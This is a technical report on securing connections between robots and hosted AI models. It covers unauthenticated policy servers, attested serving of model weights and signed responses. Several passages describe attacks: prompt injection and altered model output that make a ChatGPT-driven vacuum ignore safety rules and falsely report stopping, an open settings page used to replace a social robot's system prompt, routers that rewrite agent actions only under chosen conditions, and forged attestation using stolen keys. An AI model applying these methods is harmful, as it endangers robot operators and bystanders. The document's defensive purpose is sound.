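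Through version 0.5.1, LeRobot's client and server exchanged data without encrypting it or authenticating each other. Both also unpacked incoming data with a Python method that can run code hidden in it. According to NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, an attacker who could reach the software over the network could run any code on the server or the client. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-25874, at 9.3 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could automate the attack.

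An attacker with this access to the server could replace the model or steal it. Access to the robot's client is arguably more serious, because the robot checks version strings, certificates and signatures in software, and someone who can run code on the client can switch those checks off.

The missing authentication would matter even if the unpacking were safe. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* explains that the policy server starts without a model and loads the one the client names when it connects. Anyone who can connect can therefore choose the model. In the guide's example, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, which keeps strangers out. That setting won't work for a remote server, and the example commands include no certificate or key to replace it.

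It isn't clear whether Hugging Face has fixed the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher told the LeRobot team about it in December 2025. The team replied in January that it would have to rewrite almost all of the affected code. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said security had not been a strong focus because LeRobot was mainly a research and prototyping tool. The flaw was still unfixed in April, when VulnCheck expected a fix in version 0.6.0.

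That version came out on 7 July. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announces hundreds of bug fixes without mentioning this one. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a vulnerability record last modified on 16 July, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm one, because the April description already gave the same limit before 0.6.0 existed. Operators should check the code they have installed, and check separately for encryption and authentication, because a developer could make the unpacking safe and still leave the connection open to anyone.

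Software derived from openpi has weak defaults too. Stanford's *network_utils*, connection code for a robot simulator, is adapted from openpi's. Its client connects without encryption unless the user chooses otherwise, and its server listens on every network the machine is connected to. The client can send an API key, but the server's code doesn't check it. To make the key useful, the operator has to put another program in front of the server to check it, and turn on encryption so that the key isn't sent in readable form.

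The Stanford client also has an option to reconnect after a dropped connection. It then replaces its stored description of the server with the one from the new connection, without comparing the two. Checking the shape of an action chunk but not the server's description, as the client does, is reasonable in a simulator, where the likely problem is a programming mistake and nobody gets hurt. On a physical robot, a different server could take over in the middle of a task.

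MoveIt Pro, PickNik's commercial robot software, comes much closer to mutual authentication. PickNik's *Authenticate and Encrypt Runtime Endpoints* describes a main program that always encrypts its connections to clients and requests a secret key from them, which the software generates for each installation. Before sending this key, the desktop app uses it to check the main program's certificate. If the check fails, the app stops, so a rogue server never receives the key. Other clients can send a nonce and get back a signed statement of identity, which they compare with the fingerprint they recorded when they first paired.

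The model runs on a separate inference server that the customer provides. MoveIt Pro gives this server a bearer token, a secret that grants access to anyone who has it. The software derives the token from the main key so that the token doesn't work anywhere else. On a single machine, the two programs communicate without encryption, but other machines can't connect. If the customer moves the model to another machine, PickNik requires an encrypted connection with a verified certificate. The weak point is that the customer's own code has to reject requests without the token, which PickNik specifies but can't enforce.

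A secure connection to the server protects commands only as far as the robot's client. From there, commands often travel to the motors through ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs. Its security features are off by default, so another device on the robot's internal network may be able to send commands that no model produced. A set of tools called SROS2 adds keys and encryption, but the operator has to get a copy that nobody has tampered with. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a trojanised SROS2 package among the attacks it reviews.

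### Changing a vacuum robot's messages

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tested what an attacker between a robot and its model could do. They used a command-line simulation, then a tabletop set-up, and finally a commercial robot vacuum fitted with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The robot used an object detector and exchanged text messages with ChatGPT over the internet. In every experiment, the attacker could read, change and insert these messages.

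The team tried four attacks on ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. Two used prompt injection, in which the attacker adds instructions to the model's input. The other two changed the model's output on its way back. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which the attacker replaces the model's command with its opposite, an instruction to continue cleaning. Shaikh and colleagues found that an attacker could bypass safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false feedback. A false report that the robot has stopped would give the user less reason to check on it.

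A better model might resist the injected instructions, but it can't prevent someone from changing its answer in transit. TLS can prevent this if the robot's software checks the server's certificate. The experiments assumed an attacker who could already read and alter the messages, so they show how much damage is possible without that protection, not how often real robots lack it. Giving the robot its own certificate would add little here, because its main use is to keep strangers from sending requests to the server in the robot's name.

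### An open settings page

*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the attacker never touched the connection to the model. It studied the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics that plugs into a PC. An app on the PC connects the robot to a language model in the cloud. The app stores several "personalities", each with its own system prompt, and the user can edit them on a settings page in a browser. When the user starts the app with this page switched on, any device on the same network can open it without a password.

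The researchers first tried to manipulate the robot through conversation. They wrote 11 prompts in five categories, such as false claims of identity and attempts to get around safety rules. None succeeded, although the model saved to the robot's long-term memory a false claim that the user was an administrator. It didn't act on that claim in the same session. Eleven handwritten prompts are a small test, and the researchers point out that an automated search might have found one that worked.

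They then replaced the system prompt through the app's settings interface, once from the PC and once from another device on the same network. The robot began to answer in French after one attempt and in Spanish after the other. The change took less than two seconds and survived a restart of the app. In a further test, when someone on the network opened an outside web page, the page could save a new personality on the PC but couldn't activate it.

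An encrypted link to the cloud can't detect that an attacker has altered the prompt, because the app reads the altered prompt from its own disk and sends it to the genuine server over a properly encrypted connection. Mutual TLS would protect the attacker's prompt from tampering just as it would the operator's. Verifying the model's weights wouldn't reveal the change either.

The settings page had no login to protect it. Akingbola and colleagues recommend requiring a secret token for every change and, by default, accepting connections only from programs on the same PC. The app already restricted its motor-control service to the same PC, so it could have done this for the settings too. Some networks also block connections between wireless devices, which would have stopped the attack from the second device but not the one from the PC. The researchers also suggest showing the operator each change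 of personality and storing a keyed hash of each personality file at installation, which the app could use to detect a changed prompt before opening a session.

The researchers changed only the robot's language. They did not test whether a new prompt could make the robot use its camera or microphone against people in the room, and they used one robot with one version of the software. To see whether other developers make the same mistake, they searched public code and found 12 robot applications among 59 candidates. They could inspect 11 of these. Ten let anyone on the network change the robot's state without logging in, and the other was open because of its framework's default setting. One of the ten accepted motor commands. These were hobby and student projects, so the result doesn't show how many commercial robots are exposed, but it suggests that developers easily make this mistake.

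### The same key, a different model

A completed handshake identifies the other computer, not the model that runs on it. A hosted service may use the same name and certificate for every model, so the connection does not change when the provider reroutes gemini-2.5-pro requests to a newer model. The encrypted connection may also end at a gateway, in which case the robot has authenticated only the gateway.

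Certificates give the robot slightly better evidence of which model is running if the operator of a policy server issues a separate one for each approved model version, for example under the name "picking-v3". A robot expecting "picking-v3" would then reject a test server that has only a "picking-v4" certificate. This catches honest mistakes, but someone with administrator rights on the approved server can still load other weights, and the server will go on completing handshakes as "picking-v3". To prevent that, the private key has to stay inside hardware that reports what software it has loaded.

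## Proving which weights are loaded with attested hardware

Software running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can generate and keep a private key there that the machine's operator should not be able to read. In attested serving, the robot checks the TEE's signed report of its software before sending any images. It then checks that the server it is connected to holds the key named in the report.

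### From power-on to the first request

A large model needs an operating system, GPU drivers and serving software, so providers usually put a whole virtual machine inside the TEE. The processor encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine with keys that the host computer's own software never has. Intel's version of the technology is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in such machines, documents the start-up sequence:

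1. The processor hashes the firmware, which is the first code to run.
2. The operating system's kernel loads, and the measurement grows to include the kernel, its initial files and its command line, a short text of start-up settings.
3. The start-up code compares a configuration file on the disk with a hash in the command line. The file lists the model, the software packages and the resources the machine may use.
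4. The code attaches the disk that holds the model's weights and asks each GPU for a signed report of its own. If a GPU's report fails the check, the machine stops booting.
5. The software generates a key pair for encrypted connections, and the public key goes into the attestation report.
6. The model server starts.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the measurement as typically a hash chain. If *cᵢ* is the component that loads at step *i* and H is the hash function, the running value is *mᵢ* = H(*mᵢ₋₁* ‖ H(*cᵢ*)), where ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and their order. Tampering with the kernel can't be concealed, because the kernel's hash is added to the chain before the kernel runs, and the kernel can then add to the chain but not remove anything from it.

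On an Intel machine, the confidential virtual machine passes its report to a separate protected program on the same host. According to Intel, this program confirms that the report comes from that host and signs it with a private key that Intel vouches for.

The GPU needs its own report because it is a separate device that holds the weights and does nearly all the arithmetic. Data has to leave the processor to reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a GPU suitable for this work encrypts what it exchanges with the processor and switches off debugging tools that could expose or alter a computation. Tinfoil's start-up code checks the GPU, so a client that has verified the code knows the system would not have started with an unprotected GPU.

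The robot's client then makes three checks. It traces the report's signature back to a chip maker's certificate it already stores. It compares the measurement with the expected value. Finally, it compares the public key in the report with the one the server uses for the connection. Without this last check, a rogue server could fetch a genuine report from a TEE, forward it to the robot, and answer the robot's requests with a different model.

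### Two ways to show that a report is fresh

The key comparison blocks the simplest replay. If the provider saves Monday's report and loads another model on Tuesday, the new software doesn't have Monday's private key. But keys sometimes leak, and an old report may describe software with a flaw that the provider has since patched, so the client also needs evidence that the report is recent.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* documents two ways to get it. Cohere sells a hosted model service that runs in TEEs, and customers send requests through a small program they run themselves. The program fetches the service's public key and the attestation evidence. It checks that the evidence is authentic, that the hardware and software match an approved policy, that the key belongs to that TEE, and that the result is fresh. If any check fails, the program does not connect or send the request.

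On AMD machines, the program sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key, and the evidence must contain that nonce. Cohere calls this the background check model. Intel machines use the passport model, in which Intel Trust Authority, an online service, exchanges a nonce with the virtual machine, checks the evidence and issues a signed token. The customer's program accepts the token until it expires a few minutes later.

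One advantage of a nonce for robots is that the check doesn't depend on the robot's clock, which may be wrong. The passport model also makes the robot rely on Intel's online service to check the evidence, although customers can ask for proof that the service ran unmodified code. In both models, NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU evidence, so a long outage of that service would probably prevent new sessions.

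Cohere's program makes these checks once per session, so a robot that stays connected for a whole shift relies on a report from the start of the shift. To load different software, the provider has to restart the virtual machine, which destroys the private key and breaks the connection. The report therefore becomes misleading only if the approved software can change the model without a restart, or if somebody has broken into the TEE.

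Cohere's web app also shows a green shield next to each protected model. Cohere warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing ties it to the connection that carries their requests. A dashboard for a robot fleet would have the same problem.

### Weights arrive after the measurement

The fields Cohere lists cover the firmware, the kernel, the read-only system disk, the software containers and the GPU's firmware, with no separate entry for the model's weights. The measurement can miss the weights because the server reads them from a disk after the machine has booted, when the processor has already taken the measurement. A valid report can therefore match the right server software even if the server is running the wrong model. LeRobot's policy server is an extreme case because it loads whichever model the client names, and its code would have the same measurement with any of them.

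Tinfoil (2026) describes its open-source tool Modelwrap in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Modelwrap downloads the weights at a fixed Hugging Face commit, packs them into a read-only disk image, and divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks. The 13.5 gibibytes of weights in π0.5 would make about 3.5 million blocks.

Each block gets a 32-byte hash. A 4-kilobyte block has room for 128 of these hashes, so π0.5's hashes fill 27,648 more blocks. Hashing those blocks the same way gives 216 blocks, then two, then one. The hash of that last block is the root hash, a 32-byte weight commitment that depends on every bit of the image.

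The processor's measurement has to cover the root hash. In Tinfoil's account of Modelwrap, the root hash goes into the kernel's command line. In the company's documentation of the full system, the command line instead contains the hash of a configuration file, which contains the root hash. Either way, different weights would need a different root hash, which would change the measurement.

Whenever the model server reads a block of the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block, compares the result with the stored hash, and follows the tree up to the root. If anything differs, the server gets a read error instead of the data. Someone who changed a block would also have to change every hash above it in the tree, including the root, which would change the measurement. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013.

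The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image because it stores 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of data. For π0.5, that is about 109 mebibytes. Preparing an image took five seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2, but the provider has to do it only once per version.

The main slowdown comes at start-up. Tinfoil found that loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer when the server had not recently read them. It expects a newer Linux kernel to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity is no longer involved and the model runs at full speed. The delay would affect a robot only when its policy server restarts. These are the company's own measurements, but the tool is public, so an operator can repeat them.

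A server can also hash its own weights. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside the TEE hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. The client trusts the hash because it has verified the code that computes it. If the server hashes a file on the disk and then reads it again to load it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. The server can prevent this by hashing the copy already in protected memory or by checking every read.

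### Open and closed weights

If the weights are public, anyone can check which weights the root hash represents. According to Tinfoil, the hash depends only on the Hugging Face commit and a numbered specification of the image's layout. An operator can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and compare the result with the attested value. If the two hashes match, the server can read only those files, so a provider that switched to a 4-bit copy would fail the check.

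If the weights are secret, the operator can't compute the hash independently and can learn only whether the files have changed. For a robot, that is most of what the operator needs. Suppose the operator tests a closed VLA for a month and records the attested hash each day. If the robot later receives the same hash, the test results still apply to those weights. The operator still can't establish whether the files match the provider's description, for instance whether the model had the safety training the provider advertised.

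*Attestable Audit* suggests a way to narrow that gap. An auditing program runs inside a TEE with a suitable GPU, tests the secret weights on a benchmark, and issues a certificate that links the scores to the weights' hash. A client that sees this hash in an attestation report knows the scores belong to the model in use. The paper's example is a test of resistance to prompt injection, but a robot maker could certify the results of a collision test in the same way.

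Most of the largest providers don't offer any of this for their hosted models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but don't expose them through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any attested serving. An operator who uses one of these companies' models as a planner therefore has to rely on other checks for now. According to the paper, providers could adapt their existing hardware within two to three years if a regulator required it.

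Smaller providers already sell attested serving, and an operator can set it up for an open VLA on rented machines. *Attestable Audit* lists NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin data-centre GPUs as suitable, but a gaming card in a laboratory workstation can't produce the necessary attestation report.

### Approved versions and tested versions

A client can compare a measurement with the provider's current list of approved values, or with the value that the operator recorded during testing. Ready-made clients tend to use the provider's list, which protects customers' data well enough. A robot needs to use the operator's recorded value, because the provider may approve a version that the operator has never tested.

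In Tinfoil's shared service, a customer's client verifies a router, which runs in its own TEE, and the router verifies the TEE that runs the model. The router's code links each model name to a specific software repository, so the router's measurement covers that link. But the router accepts the latest release from the repository. If Tinfoil released a new version with different weights, the router would accept it and the router's measurement would stay the same, so a robot that verified only the router would not detect the change.

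The router publishes a list of the models it serves, with each model's release and expected measurement. It produces the list inside its TEE, so a robot that has verified the router can fetch the list over the same connection and compare the model's entry with the value the robot has stored. A customer who runs a private Tinfoil container has more control, because the weights change only when the customer releases a new configuration.

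Cohere's equivalent is its approval policy. Cohere publishes each version of the policy in a public log, with the measurements of every approved workload. On AMD machines, the client can also see the hash of the applied policy. An operator can store this hash and the individual measurements, and have the robot stop when they change.

A security patch to the kernel changes the measurement, so a robot that accepts only one value stops working when the provider installs the patch. The operator has to learn of the patch in advance and decide how much to retest. The hardware records the stages separately, which helps with that decision. Intel's TDX has one register for the initial firmware and four more for later stages, including one for the serving software and its configuration. If only a firmware register has changed, a short test may be enough.

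### The rest of the served system

The same weights can produce different behaviour when precision, chunk length or image contrast changes, so the measurement also has to cover the other parts of the served system. For each part, the table lists ways it can change without affecting a hash of the weights, and ways to include it in the measurement.

| Part | How it can change unnoticed | How to cover it |
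| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The server adds text from a database | Put the text in the measured configuration, or have the robot send the whole prompt and measure the code that assembles it |
| Adapter | The server loads it while running | Hash it together with the base weights and switch off later loading |
| Decoding settings and chunk length | Someone edits the server's defaults | Set them in the measured command or configuration file |
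| Precision | The server converts the weights after reading them | Fix the setting that controls conversion and measure the server's code |
| Preprocessing | A separate program or file prepares the images and joint readings | Put the code and the scaling values in the measured image |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. If a server hashed only the base model, its operator could swap the adapter without changing the hash. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes both together at start-up and uses that hash for every later request. A separate statement signed inside the TEE ties the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt.

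Tinfoil's configuration file contains the root hash of the weights and the full command that starts the model server, so the measurement also covers settings in that command, such as numerical precision. It doesn't cover settings sent with each request, but the robot chooses those itself, and the encrypted connection protects them in transit.

Preprocessing is easier to overlook with VLAs than with language models. *vla.cpp* (2026) notes that VLA software combines preprocessing, the neural network and the conversion of the network's output into actions, often inside the code used for training. The conversion uses stored numbers that describe the range of each joint. Doubling one of these numbers could make a joint move twice as far as it should, even with identical weights.

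### A measurement shows which code runs

A matching measurement shows that the expected code is running, but doesn't show that the code is benign (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). For example, a server program could contain a rule that sends one request in fifty to a cheaper model. If that rule was there when the operator recorded the measurement, every later check would still match.

To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program whose hash appears in the report. That requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. Tinfoil publishes its source and says anyone can rebuild its virtual machine image byte for byte. If a provider keeps its serving code secret, an operator can still detect changes to it, but not a rule that was there from the start.

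*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that remote attestation certifies the installed software but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. An attacker could exploit a flaw in approved software to take it over while it runs, without changing the start-up measurement. This is a good reason to keep the software in the TEE small.

### The cost in speed

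In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based on outputs could miss model substitution, and concluded that TEEs offer the most robust protection against it. To measure how much a TEE slows a model, they ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 GPU with and without one. With one request at a time, the TEE increased the wait for the first token (a word or part of one) from 65 to 71 milliseconds and reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by only 3%, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

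Cai and colleagues say total output under load matters most to providers, because they charge by the token. A robot's operator cares more about how long each answer takes, so the low figure of 3% offers little reassurance. Other measurements follow the same pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8% on H100 GPUs that shrank as the batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar trend on the newer H200 and found that its attestation software added no runtime overhead.

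The more recent *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with its confidential mode on and off, and explains what causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, give a headline figure of only 1–3% performance loss for a well-configured system, but they also report much larger losses for software with default settings.

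On a single GPU, the arithmetic was hardly any slower. The delay came mostly from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. Programs can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a series of commands and replays them as one. The table gives results from one B200 GPU.

| Set-up | Effect of confidential mode |
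| --- | --- |
| Test program, commands sent one by one | Each step takes 2.41 times as long |
| Test program, one CUDA graph | Each step takes 1.04 times as long |
| vLLM with Qwen3.5-9B, no CUDA graph | Each step takes 1.94 times as long |
| vLLM with Qwen3.5-9B, several partial graphs | Each step takes 1.50 times as long |
| SGLang as released, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% less output |
| SGLang with patches, Qwen2.5-72B | Less than 1% difference in the test with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests |

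The explanation closely matches the vLLM result with partial graphs, where the software sent about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds per command, the expected delay is 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds. With SGLang, the problem was instead that confidential mode forced the GPU to wait while the processor read each token. The patches let the GPU and processor work at the same time again.

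All of these tests used language models. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) warns that a VLA controlling a single robot handles one request at a time, and language-model servers are not built for that. The percentages may therefore not apply to VLAs, but the added delay per command allows a rough estimate. If a VLA sent 3,000 separate commands to compute an action chunk, confidential mode would add 36 milliseconds, or 16% of the 229 milliseconds in Nishio's example. Using one CUDA graph would remove most of that delay. Moving the camera images to the GPU would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. The number of commands is a guess, so an operator would have to measure the actual model.

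Confidential mode also slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with it on and 51.6 with it off. At those rates, loading π0.5 onto the GPU would take about four seconds instead of 0.3. They did not measure how long the machine takes to start or to produce its attestation report.

For a robot, the slowest response times matter as much as the average, because one late action chunk can make it pause. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a measurable slowdown in confidential mode, but lists the slowest response times among the results still to be reported. An operator with a tight deadline should measure them with confidential mode on and off before choosing a provider.

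### Stolen attestation keys

Attestation depends on the chip maker's signing keys staying secret inside the hardware. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can extract them. They built a device for under $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment, that observes the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data stored at the same memory address always encrypts to the same output. They used these repetitions to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

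With such a key, an attacker can use any computer to sign a report containing any measurement. The team also passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own, and ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while the checks still passed. A dishonest server operator could send a robot the correct root hash for the tested weights while running another model. The Hacker News quoted the researchers as saying they could return incorrect output this way. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

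On AMD's latest servers, the team extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. An attacker who extracted a server's connection key this way could impersonate that server to a robot, even though the server's attestation report was genuine.

Researchers had broken TEEs through their memory before. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, an attack that faked AMD attestation reports with less than $10 of equipment. Two more attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before TEE.fail but worked only on an older type of memory.

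The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update could change the memory encryption of processors already in use. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates, released in December 2025, for another physical attack that the company considers out of scope.

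Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers' position is easier to defend for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards and staff and mainly fears other tenants or hackers. But many services advertise TEEs as a way to avoid trusting whoever runs the hardware at all, and Chuang and colleagues criticised the gap between that promise and the chip makers' position. A robot's operator who wants proof that the provider hasn't swapped the model is relying on the services' promise.

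### Who can still forge a report

Despite TEE.fail, attested serving still works as designed against a data-centre administrator who can log in remotely but can't open the machines. It also works against an attacker on the network, or a reseller that only forwards requests, unless they get hold of a suitable server or a stolen key.

Attestation is much weaker against a provider that owns its hardware. The provider can extract a key from one server in private and use it to forge reports for all the others. The equipment needed to extract the key costs far less than a data-centre GPU, so the price would not deter a company that saved money by serving a smaller model. The deterrents are the number of employees who would have to keep quiet and the damage if one of them didn't. Outsiders can also buy a server, extract its key at home, and forge reports that appear to come from a legitimate host,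 though they still need a way to redirect the robot's traffic.

Later defences try to establish where a machine is and who owns it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that an ordinary Intel attestation from a data centre looks the same as one from an attacker's garage. It says that, among the large clouds, Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that a machine runs in its data centres, while Google had no equivalent for ordinary confidential virtual machines. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm that machines are where their owners say they are, which is hard to do for a large fleet.

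Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a more general method in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. A signed statement would confirm that a machine with a given hardware identifier belongs to a named owner, and the client would compare this identifier with the one in the attestation report. The client would reject a key taken from a server in somebody's garage, because no trusted cloud company has endorsed that server. The proposal is still a draft. The statements last five years by default, so a client could keep accepting one long after the machine is sold. The forum poster knew of no equivalent for AMD.

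An operator with a few dedicated servers can get a similar benefit now by listing the identifiers of their processors and rejecting any processor not on the list. This is impractical for a shared service that moves requests among thousands of machines.

The owner of an approved machine can still open it, despite any endorsement or list. The least trust is therefore needed when the company that supplies the model rents its machines from a separate cloud company. The supplier, which may have a reason to substitute a cheaper model, then has no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company that does have access gains little from the substitution.

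## Signing each response

Attestation lets the robot check the software at the other end of its encrypted connection. But in many installations the robot is connected to a gateway, and the model runs somewhere else. Once the connection closes, neither side can prove to an accident investigator which model sent the output. A signed response helps with both problems, because the signature travels with the output through every machine and stays in the log.

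### Where the encryption ends

Many programs reach models through a router, a gateway that offers several providers' models at one address. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, a router ends the client's TLS connection, decrypts the request, and opens a second connection to the provider. The router can therefore read and rewrite everything that passes between the client and the provider, even when both connections are secure.

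The paper is mainly about coding assistants. It describes four things a dishonest router can do: rewrite an action in a reply, swap a software package for a malicious one with a similar name, make such changes only under chosen conditions, and copy secrets from the traffic. A router in front of a robot's planner could change the waypoint in a "navigate" call to another on the robot's list, and the robot's own checks would accept it. If the router did this only after the thousandth request, an operator who sent a few hundred test requests would find nothing wrong.

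The paper's remedy, AEGIS, moves the part of the router that handles readable data into a TEE. The client verifies the TEE before sending anything, and the code inside forwards requests and replies unchanged. The provider doesn't have to do anything, but the design assumes that the provider is honest, so it can't reveal a swapped model. The added delay grows with the size of the request, from 5.7 milliseconds for a small one to 52 for one megabyte and 183 for four. A robot that sends 0.78 megabytes of uncompressed images would probably wait about 40 milliseconds longer for each action chunk.

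If the computer that runs the model signs its reply, a router can't change the reply without invalidating the signature, though the router can still read the camera images.

A signature also gives the operator evidence of what the provider sent, which TLS doesn't. TLS protects each message with a tag computed from a key that the robot and the server share, so either could have produced the tag. After a collision, the operator can show an investigator a log of what the robot received, but the provider can claim that the operator wrote the log afterwards. Only the signer holds the private key used to sign responses, so to deny sending a signed response, the provider would have to argue that someone stole the key.

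### What the signature covers

To sign an action chunk, the server puts nine fields in a record *R* and computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *L* ‖ *R*). *L* is a fixed label, such as "action-chunk-v1", which prevents anyone from presenting a signature on another kind of message as a signature on a chunk. The table lists the nine fields, each with an attack that could work if the server left it out.

| Field | Attack that could work without it |
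| --- | --- |
| Hash of the observation | A gateway sends the server a picture of an empty table, then passes the resulting fast movement to a robot with someone's hand in front of it |
| Hash of the output | An attacker keeps the signature and changes the actions |
| Weight commitment | The server answers with another of its models and signs with the same key |
| Configuration hash | The server runs the tested weights with an untested chunk length, or with a system prompt that has lost a line |
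| Robot identity | A gateway forwards one robot's request under another robot's account, and the server scales the actions for the wrong arm |
| Session identity | The robot restarts and counts from zero, and an attacker replays message 17 of yesterday's session as message 17 of today's |
| Sequence number | An attacker swaps two genuine chunks, so the arm lowers before it has moved clear of the shelf |
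| Time of issue | A gateway holds every reply until just before it expires, and the operator blames a slow model |
| Expiry | An attacker delivers a genuine chunk two seconds late, after someone has stepped into the robot's path |

The observation hash should cover everything the robot sent, which means the images, the joint readings, the instruction and a nonce. Without the nonce, a stationary robot whose camera has failed might send the same black frame repeatedly, and any earlier reply to that frame would match.

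With the nonce included, this one hash prevents most replay, reordering and use of replies on another robot, as long as the robot keeps track of which request each reply should answer. The separate fields add only a few bytes but are still useful. A robot that keeps moving while the server computes may have several requests open at once, and the sequence number shows which reply is the newest. An investigator can also read the robot's identity and the message number directly from these fields, but can't recover them from a hash.

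Most of these fields have precedents. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signing format for language-model services that contains hashes of the request and the output, a nonce, and optional issue and expiry times. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a log of an AI agent's actions for regulators. The log includes a hash of the model's weights, and its numbered entries form a hash chain, so nobody can remove or reorder them unnoticed.

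The robot already knows or can compute every value except the two times. A server could send only the times and the signature, and the robot would fill in the rest before checking the signature. The times take 16 bytes and the full record takes about 184. The full record is probably worth sending, because the robot can then report which value was wrong, not just that the signature failed.

If the expiry is a duration, such as 400 milliseconds after the robot captured the image, the robot can enforce it with its own timer and doesn't need a correct clock.

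Both sides have to hash the same bytes. Most hosted models exchange JSON, a text format in which two programs can write the same data with different spacing, or write 1 as 1.0. Guan's format converts each message to a standard form before hashing it, but does not cover binary data such as the action arrays that openpi's server returns. For those, the simplest rule is to hash the bytes that cross the network. If a gateway recompresses the camera images, the check correctly fails, because the model received different pixels from the ones the robot sent.

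Some changes to a model's output on its way to the robot are legitimate. In the arrangement that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, an edge server turns the cloud model's plan into robot commands, so the cloud model's signature can't match what the robot receives. Guan proposes that each trusted intermediary sign a receipt containing the hashes of what it received and what it sent. The robot can then follow the receipts from the command back to the plan, although it can't use them to tell whether the translation was correct.

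An attacker can also delete the signature. This works if the robot accepts unsigned replies, perhaps because the operator introduced signing gradually and never made it compulsory. In Guan's format, a client can mark signing as required, and a server that can't sign should then return an error. The robot also has to reject unsigned replies itself, because the attacker could remove the mark before the request reaches the server.

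Even a complete record can be wrong if the server signs at the wrong moment. Suppose the model crashes and the serving software sends whatever is left in its output buffer. The record would then pair a new observation with the previous chunk, and the signature would still be valid. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) guards against this kind of error on small devices that run their own models. Its protected code issues a proof only if the model's program has run to completion after the request arrived. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time on the test board.

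### Streamed replies

Planners often send their answers a piece at a time. Signing every piece separately would be wasteful, so Guan links the pieces in a hash chain. In slightly simplified form, if *q* is the hash of the request and *pᵢ* is piece number *i*, the server computes

*c₀* = H(*q*) and *cᵢ* = H(*cᵢ₋₁* ‖ H(*i* ‖ *pᵢ*)),

and signs the last value, *cₙ*. Changing, removing, inserting or swapping a piece changes the final value, so the signature no longer matches.

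If a response is signed only at the end, a robot that acts on the text as it arrives will act before it can check the signature. Suppose a planner streams "drive to the loading door" and then "but wait if the forklift is moving". Without forging anything, an attacker could cut the connection after the first part, and the robot would drive without ever receiving the instruction to wait.

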